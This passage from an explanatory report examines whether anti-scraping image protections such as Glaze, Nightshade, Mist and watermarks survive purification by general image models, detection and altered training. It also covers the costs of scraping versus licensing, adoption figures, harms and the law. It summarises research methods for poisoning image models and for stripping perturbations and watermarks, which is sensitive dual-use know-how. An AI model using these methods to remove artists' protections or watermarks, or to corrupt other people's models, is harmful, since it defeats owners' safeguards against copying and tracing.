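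### Asking a general image model to clean the picture

Removing the perturbations may no longer require specialised programs. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave treated pictures to ordinary image-editing models, with a written instruction such as "Denoise the image" and no information about the protection. They used OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

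They tested six schemes. Some are meant to prevent misuse, and others hide a mark that lets the owner recognise a picture or trace its use in training.

| Scheme | What the researchers measured | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Faces rebuilt with the right identity | 0% | 78% |
| Mist, against style copying | Copies with the right style in CLIP's top three | 1% | 75% |
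| SIREN, for tracing training pictures | Generated pictures traced | 100% | 2% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

Newer and larger models usually did better. Against UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded 78% of the time and version 1.5 only 63%, which was no better than smoothing the picture. If this trend continues, old perturbations will become easier to remove even if nobody works on removing them.

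The study did not include Glaze or Nightshade, so Mist is the closest comparison. For the result in the table, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 treated Van Gogh paintings. CLIP ranked Van Gogh in its top three for 48% of the copies after INSIGHT, a specialised removal method, and for 75% after FLUX. But it ranked him first for only 4% after FLUX. The base model had already learned Van Gogh's style, which makes it easy to copy.

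FLUX changed the paintings much more than Mist had. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the paintings treated with Mist scored 0.81 against the originals, and those cleaned with FLUX scored 0.43. This supports the Glaze developers' point that removing a perturbation also removes some of the artist's own detail. The copies still improved, so the detail that survived cleaning was evidently more useful to the model than the detail under the perturbation.

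Another experiment compared GPT Image 1 with noisy upscaling and LightShed on photographs of cats treated with Mist. The researchers used textual inversion to learn from each group of five photographs, and 21 people across two studies compared the generated pictures. In 87 to 100% of pairs, they judged that the picture made after cleaning with GPT Image 1 showed a cat better than the one made after noisy upscaling or LightShed. They also preferred more than 80% of the GPT Image 1 pictures to pictures made from untreated photographs. GPT Image 1 seems to have improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. That doesn't matter when the goal is a picture of a cat, but a painting changed in this way may no longer look like the artist's work.

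Raters preferred pictures from untreated photographs to pictures from photographs cleaned with LightShed more than 85% of the time, and Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. However, they found no significant difference between pictures from untreated photographs and pictures from uncleaned, Mist-treated ones. Mist's effect was therefore hard to see in this test, and raters may have disliked the LightShed pictures because LightShed damaged the photographs, not because it left Mist in place. The experiment is good evidence that GPT Image 1 produces attractive training pictures, but weak evidence about which method removes perturbations best.

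### When protection makes editing easier

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that perturbations meant to prevent editing could make an edited picture follow the written instruction more closely. It attributes this to the perturbation giving the model more freedom to change the picture while it removes noise. If someone asks a model to put a person from a photograph into a different scene, the edit might therefore match the request better with the treated photograph than with the original.

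This finding concerns tools that protect images from editing, such as PhotoGuard. Glaze and Nightshade act during training, so the finding doesn't show that they backfire in the same way. An edit can also follow an instruction closely and still be poor, for example if the person in it looks wrong.

### Training around the poison

Someone copying an artist's work may not need to remove the perturbation. In a 2025 conference paper, *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues changed the training procedure so that the model learns less from the perturbation.

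Styborski and colleagues' method exploits how AdvDM and similar tools raise the training error averaged over all noise levels. When the picture is almost entirely noise, the model can get a low error by returning its input, and small changes to the original pixels make little difference. The perturbation therefore raises the error mostly at low and middle noise levels. Styborski and colleagues checked this with 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 treated with a version of AdvDM. The treated pictures caused larger errors at low and middle levels but not at high ones.

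They then compressed the pictures as JPEGs, trained only at high noise levels, and ignored errors outside the part of each picture that showed the object to be learned. Compression alone was not enough. Against six kinds of perturbation, the three steps together made textual inversion work better than earlier defences did, and about as well as it did on clean pictures.

Skipping the lower noise levels in training may work better for objects than for styles. A handbag's shape is still partly visible under heavy noise and occupies one part of the picture, while brushwork is fine detail spread over the whole canvas. A developer training a base model couldn't skip those levels, because the model needs them to learn fine detail. The method therefore mainly threatens people who want to keep a particular object or character out of a hobbyist's model.

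### Twenty pictures or a hundred million

Styborski and colleagues object to purification partly because running every picture in a dataset through a diffusion model takes so long. The purification that Wu and colleagues timed took about 45 seconds per picture on an old graphics card. At that speed, a copyist could easily clean 20 pictures in 15 minutes, but the same card would need more than a century to clean a web-scale collection.

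Using a commercial model also costs money for each picture. In several experiments, Pleimling and colleagues ran GPT Image 1 on only part of their data because they couldn't afford to run it on everything. The cost would hardly matter for 20 pictures.

A developer doesn't have to purify the whole collection, though, and can instead run a detector like LightShed on it and purify only the pictures it flags. Detection is much faster because it needs only one pass through a network for each picture, while purification repeats its denoising step many times. If 2.5 million pictures in the collection were treated, as in the earlier guess based on Nightshade's downloads, purifying them would take about three and a half years on the old card, or a little over a day on a thousand such cards. Dropping them from the collection would take almost no time. The size of a web collection therefore protects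 treated pictures much less once a developer can detect them.

The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research. Phillip Rieger, one of LightShed's creators, told Fast Company Middle East that the team had warned the makers of the tools. A company with its own researchers could still build something similar from the published description.

### Whether newer protections have held up

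Pleimling and colleagues counted more than 30 papers on protective perturbations for images at leading conferences since 2024. None of the six schemes they tested resisted removal well. VINE held up best against the general image models because it hides its mark in broad, gradual variations of the picture, which denoising tends to preserve. But much of the mark sat near the edges, so cropping away 0.7% of the picture and resizing it cut the detection rate to 7%.

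The researchers also tried to design perturbations that would survive their cleaning method, by including the cleaning model in the process that computes the perturbation. For UnGANable, they tried this on 17 pictures that the model had previously cleaned successfully, and only about three of the new perturbations survived. Including the cleaning model seemed to prevent the program from finding a strong perturbation. For SIREN, cleaning still cut the detection rate from 99% to zero. Two attempts don't prove that such a design is impossible, but they show that knowing the cleaning method isn't enough to make perturbations that reliably survive it.

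*DCT-Shield* (2025) describes a newer tool designed to protect pictures against editing by changing their frequency components instead of individual pixels. The paper reports better resistance to purification, and one version of the tool is designed for heavy JPEG compression. Users can strengthen the protection, but this makes the changes easier to see. Pleimling and colleagues did not test the tool, and it isn't designed to stop anyone from training on a picture.

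The same trade-off limits any answer to LightShed. A perturbation would have to be much more random to escape a network that has learned its pattern, and added randomness risks spoiling the picture for people. The Glaze Project lists only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks on Glaze, and it has announced no change aimed at LightShed. Foerster and her colleagues have thought about how to build a much stronger perturbation, but she told Fast Company that they couldn't guarantee it would withstand other attacks.

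## Do tools that can be beaten still deter scraping?

Researchers have found ways around both Glaze and Nightshade, and the tools' makers expect more workarounds. They argue that the tools are still worth releasing because a developer who scrapes without permission has to deal with the poison somehow, and if that costs enough, asking permission becomes cheaper.

### Why the makers don't rely on opt-outs

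Artists can already ask developers to leave their work alone. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should skip, and some companies accept opt-out requests. But robots.txt can't block a crawler that disregards it. MediaNama quotes Nightshade's developers as saying that companies can ignore opt-out lists "with zero consequences". Few companies publish their training data, so an artist usually can't tell whether a company kept its word.

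Opt-outs also tend to come late. Yacura (2024) points out in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's form for artists removes pictures only from future datasets and helps only artists who know it exists.

Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch because someone keeps stealing it, according to The Week's *Nightshade* (2024). *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into 'Poison' for Generative AI Image Engines* reproduces a statement in which the developers say the tool imposes "a small incremental price on each piece of data scraped" without authorisation, and that the goal is not to break models.

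Nightshade damages a model only when the training data includes enough treated pictures. But a developer who wants to screen them out has to pay to check every picture, treated or not. So Nightshade could in principle raise the cost of scraping without ever corrupting a model, provided that checking is expensive.

In 2023 it seemed that poisoning might deter scraping. Shan told Keegan that the team had designed the poison to make it very hard to separate good data from bad on artists' websites, which would give companies and artists a reason to work together. LightShed has since made that separation much easier.

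### The developer's choice

A developer who wants $N$ pictures can license them at a price $\ell$ each. Otherwise the developer can scrape them and then filter out the treated ones, clean the treated ones, or train on everything and accept the risk. Licensing is the cheapest choice only if

$$\ell N \;<\; \min\{\,dN + vtN,\;\; dN + ctN,\;\; PH\,\}$$

where $d$ is the cost of checking one picture, $t$ is the share of pictures that artists have treated, $v$ is what the developer loses by dropping a picture, and $c$ is the cost of cleaning one. $P$ is the chance that enough poison gets through to do damage, and $H$ is the cost of that damage.

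Some rough numbers help here. Take the 600 million pictures of LAION-Aesthetic, and keep the earlier guess that 2.5 million of them are treated. Training the first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, or $4 per hour of GPU time. Purification took 45 seconds per picture on an old card, which would be five cents at that rate. If a detector can check 100 pictures a second (another guess), the bill looks like this:

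| Choice | Assumption | Cost | Per picture in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| License everything | One cent per picture | $6 million | 1 cent |
| Filter | Drop the 2.5 million flagged pictures | $7,000, plus the value of the lost pictures | about 0.001 cents |
| Clean | Purify the 2.5 million flagged pictures | $132,000 | 0.02 cents |
| Accept the risk | Poisoning is certain, and the developer retrains once from scratch | $600,000 | 0.1 cents |

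Licensing the pictures, even at a cent each, costs ten times as much as retraining the whole model. But retraining on the same pictures wouldn't help, so the developer would also have to find the poisoned ones.

The numbers most open to challenge are in the last row. A company with a damaged model also loses time, staff and customers, and training a leading model today costs far more than $600,000. If the chance of damage is 10%, the damage would have to cost more than $60 million for a $6 million licence to be the better deal. The loss could be that large for a big company's main product. But the developer pays only the lowest cost on the right-hand side, so a large $H$ doesn't help the artists while filtering stays cheap.

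The makers' argument therefore holds only if enough artists treat enough pictures of the same subjects, scrapers collect those pictures, and developers believe that the poison is there and works. It also requires that no detector cost less than permission to use the pictures, which looks like the condition least likely to hold.

If a developer drops every treated picture, the artists' work stays out of the model, which Shan and colleagues count as a partial success, but the artists don't get paid. If the developer licensed pictures instead, it would probably go to a stock library that can sell millions of them under one contract, and the illustrator who ran Nightshade might get none of the money.

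Glaze is meant to deter hobbyists, but they can remove its protection from the few pictures they need in minutes. The main obstacles are knowing how and making the effort. These may well stop some casual copyists, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### How many people use the tools

Nightshade's 250,000 downloads in five days surprised even Zhao. He told an audience that Glaze reached five million downloads in its first 21 months, which would be around the end of 2024, and University of Chicago Magazine later put the count at almost seven million. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) gives more than 8.8 million for the two tools together by June 2025. If the magazine's count is from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for around two million of those.

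These are large numbers for free research software, but downloads are a poor measure of how many pictures artists have treated. An artist who installs each new version is counted several times, one who uses WebGlaze isn't counted at all, and some people surely download a tool and never treat a picture. The Glaze Project designed Glaze to send no artwork back to its servers, so the project can't count treated pictures directly. The program contacts the servers to check for updates, so the project might be able to estimate how many copies are in active use, but it doesn't appear to have published an estimate.

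Nightshade also has a collective-action problem that Glaze mostly avoids. An artist who Glazes a portfolio gets whatever protection Glaze offers, but one who runs Nightshade on it bears the whole burden and adds only a tiny amount to a shared stock of poison, which does nothing until many other people have treated pictures of the same things. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* makes this point and says that disrupting a large model would take millions of poisoned pictures. That figure is too high for corrupting a single rare word, but about right for corrupting all of them. The article also sees symbolic value in the tools as something that unites artists. It quotes Jingna Zhang, the founder of the artists' network Cara, who calls Glaze a "very first step" in people coming together to build tools for artists.

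### No released model is known to be damaged

Nobody appears to have shown that Nightshade or Glaze harmed a base model released by a company. All the published damage is in models that researchers poisoned themselves. In 2023, AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* quoted an outside expert who had not yet seen real-world poisoning attacks on modern models. There is still no public example three years later, after millions of downloads.

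This is evidence against large effects, because users would have posted the pictures within hours if a popular generator drew cows when people asked for cars. It is much weaker evidence against small effects, because generators make plenty of mistakes anyway and a slightly worse success rate on "supergirl" could have many causes. A company that finds a corrupted word in testing can fix it before release and has no reason to tell anyone. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they usually can't search it for treated pictures.

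Successful deterrence would be just as hard to see, because the public would not notice if a company stopped scraping portfolio sites for fear of poisoned images.

Outsiders could test a new generator for Nightshade's effects without seeing its training data. Since Nightshade is supposed to use one substitute for all pictures with a given tag, researchers could run it on pictures with a few hundred different tags and work out from the altered features which substitute it chooses for each. They could then ask the generator for thousands of pictures of each tagged subject and see whether its mistakes resemble that substitute more often than an older model's do. Ordinary errors shouldn't cause such an increase, so a clear one would be hard to explain without the poison. Finding no increase would at least put an upper limit on the effect.

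### What developers have said and changed

Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing it. None of the four seems to have said publicly whether it has found treated pictures in its data, and Midjourney and Adobe don't seem to have either.

OpenAI has come closest to responding to these tools. When MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI, Midjourney and Stability AI for comment, only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson didn't address poisoning directly but said the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". The remark is at most a sign that OpenAI knows about the tools. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* concludes from it that the tools must work, but a company would say much the same about an attack that had never harmed it.

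Some companies have changed how they treat artists' work, but the timing or the motive usually suggests that Glaze and Nightshade were not the cause. The biggest opt-out came before either tool was released. In December 2022 Spawning, a start-up that lets people search training data for their own pictures, announced that Stability AI would honour opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By the deadline of 3 March 2023, the requests covered 80 million pictures, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Glaze came out later that month and Nightshade in January 2024.

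Eighty million is also 32 times the 2.5 million treated pictures guessed at above. When a company cooperates, a list does far more than the tools can. The tools' makers would answer, correctly, that most companies don't have to cooperate.

After OpenAI released a new image mode in ChatGPT in March 2025, it added safeguards against prompts that ask for the style of a living artist. LightShed's creators mention this on their website but don't credit Glaze or Nightshade for it, and they warn that other companies may not do the same. Several companies sell generators trained on pictures they have the rights to. Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images were already offering to cover customers' legal costs for such generators when Nightshade appeared, which suggests they were worried about lawsuits. No company seems to have attributed a licence or change of policy to either tool.

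The World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023) reported a hope that the tool would push companies towards paying royalties, but that hope is so far unrealised.

Spawning has doubts about altering pictures. For *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, the company trained one model on Glazed works by Salvador Dalí and another on the same works with the Glaze removed. It thought both models conveyed Dalí's style, the second more clearly. The test is weak because Spawning judged the results by eye and has a stake in opt-outs, and because its example prompt asked for a painting of a clock, a subject strongly associated with Dalí.

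But Spawning does not oppose poisoning in principle. Communications of the ACM describes the company's tool Kudurru, which works on the website instead of the picture. It is designed to recognise scrapers and can block them or send them a different picture, while human visitors still see the right one. A scraper may then pair the wrong picture with the page's original caption, creating an ordinary mislabelled pair. A developer's usual filters and new captions should deal with these pairs fairly easily, but a scraper that gets the wrong file never gets the artwork, so no later program can recover it from that file.

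### What the tools cost artists

Both programs are free, but running them takes time. Without a suitable graphics card, treating a portfolio of 200 pictures with Nightshade would take 67 hours at 20 minutes each. A busy computer might need five hours per picture, which would bring the total to about six weeks. The Glaze Project found that many artists work mainly on mobile devices, and it started WebGlaze for them in August 2023.

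An artist who uses Nightshade may also need Glaze. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* recommends that artists whose style someone might copy run Nightshade first and Glaze second, rather than post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. The university admits that the two programs interfere with each other somewhat. Using both also puts two sets of changes on one picture, and the artist has to repeat the work when a new version comes out.

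Some artists accept the visible marks because the alternatives are worse. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* reports that before Glaze, artists had begun to take their work down or post it only at low resolution, which hurt their careers because they get jobs through online portfolios. Scientific American says artists may see noticeable marks as a necessary sacrifice.

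The tools can make artists less safe if they would otherwise have kept their work offline. An illustrator who has to post work to find clients benefits from even weak protection, apart from the time it takes and the marks it leaves. But one who posts work only because Glaze seems to make that safe takes on a risk that can't be undone once somebody saves a copy. Brown Political Review makes the same criticism, and Hanna Foerster, LightShed's first author, warned through the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools are "still at risk".

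The Glaze Project replies that its critics underestimate artists' resilience, and it warns users plainly on its website that Glaze is not a permanent solution. Neither side has a survey of how many artists posted work they would otherwise have held back, and that number matters more to this dispute than another removal method would.

### Who else could be harmed

Large companies can deal with poisoned pictures more easily than small developers can. A large company can build one detector and run it on everything, so the cost per picture is tiny. A university group or small open project that trains on public web data has fewer people to do this and may not know that it should. Nightshade could therefore do the most harm to developers with the least money, including some who publish their datasets so that artists can see what is in them. An open project that honours opt-outs is at less risk,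 provided that artists who use Nightshade also opt out.

Nightshade itself should do little harm to people who use screen readers, because it relies on a truthful tag. But a one-word tag makes a poor description. The University of Chicago suggests tagging a photograph of a girl in a forest as "girl", and an artist who copies that into the alt text leaves out the forest. A full sentence containing the word would serve blind visitors better, though it might weaken the poison.

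Falsifying alt text by hand would directly harm blind visitors. Wu and colleagues' method, which makes captioning models describe a cat as a handbag, might harm them too. Blind people increasingly use the same kind of model to describe pictures that have no alt text, and a picture that misleads a developer's captioning model could also mislead theirs. Nightshade mostly avoids this problem, since captioning models still tend to describe pictures altered with it correctly.

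Somebody could also use the technique to corrupt a competitor's brand name, for example. Zhao has acknowledged the risk of malicious use, but said that attackers would need thousands of samples to do real damage to the larger models. That figure fits the dilution estimates better than the claim that a hundred samples are enough, and it applies equally to artists.

*Data poisoning anti AI theft tools emerge* quotes two views of the ethics. An interviewee named Hancock judges by intent. Hancock finds it acceptable to tell scrapers to stay away, but not to try to ruin a model or to poison the data that teaches cars to recognise road signs. Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts the responsibility on whoever takes the picture without permission.

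Some of Nightshade's newer supporters do not meet Hancock's standard. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a loose online movement that wants to make AI models, including image generators, less useful in general, which is a different aim from making licences competitive. The movement's advice about pictures is also limited. *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, a post SugarRhi~ shared in October 2026, recommends Nightshade for photographers and visual artists and PhotoGuard against editing, but leaves out Glaze, which Nightshade's makers tell many artists to add.

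### The law

Artists who own the copyright in their pictures are generally free to alter them before posting. Bick (2024), writing for lawyers, calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique". The main doubt comes from computer-crime law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who knowingly transmit information and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. Gadget Review's *People Are Quietly Sabotaging AI Models From the Inside* says that such laws in the US and UK could in theory reach data poisoning. Artists can argue convincingly that the developer came and took the picture. People who upload thousands of mislabelled pictures to wreck a model would find it harder to defend themselves. No court appears to have decided such a case.

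Removing a perturbation probably doesn't break the main US rule against circumvention, in section 1201 of the Copyright Act. That rule forbids bypassing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work", such as encryption, and anyone can open and view a Glazed picture. Another part of the section bans trade in tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, but it doesn't ban removal itself. It is unclear whether Glaze would count as such a measure, because copyright doesn't protect a style. EU law may be more favourable to artists. The 2001 Copyright Directive protects measures that restrict unauthorised uses of a work, including encryption, scrambling or "other transformation of the work". However, the measure must achieve its protective purpose, and a developer would cite research on removing perturbations to argue that Glaze doesn't.

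The EU also gives opt-outs the legal force that Nightshade's makers say they lack. Under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, companies may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, which owners can do for online work with a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and to publish a summary of their training content. Research organisations have a separate exception that artists can't opt out of. Artists still have trouble proving that a company ignored an opt-out, since the summary needn't list every picture. A perturbation is a doubtful substitute for a notice because a crawler can't read it without a special detector, so an artist in Europe who uses Nightshade has reason to post an ordinary opt-out as well.
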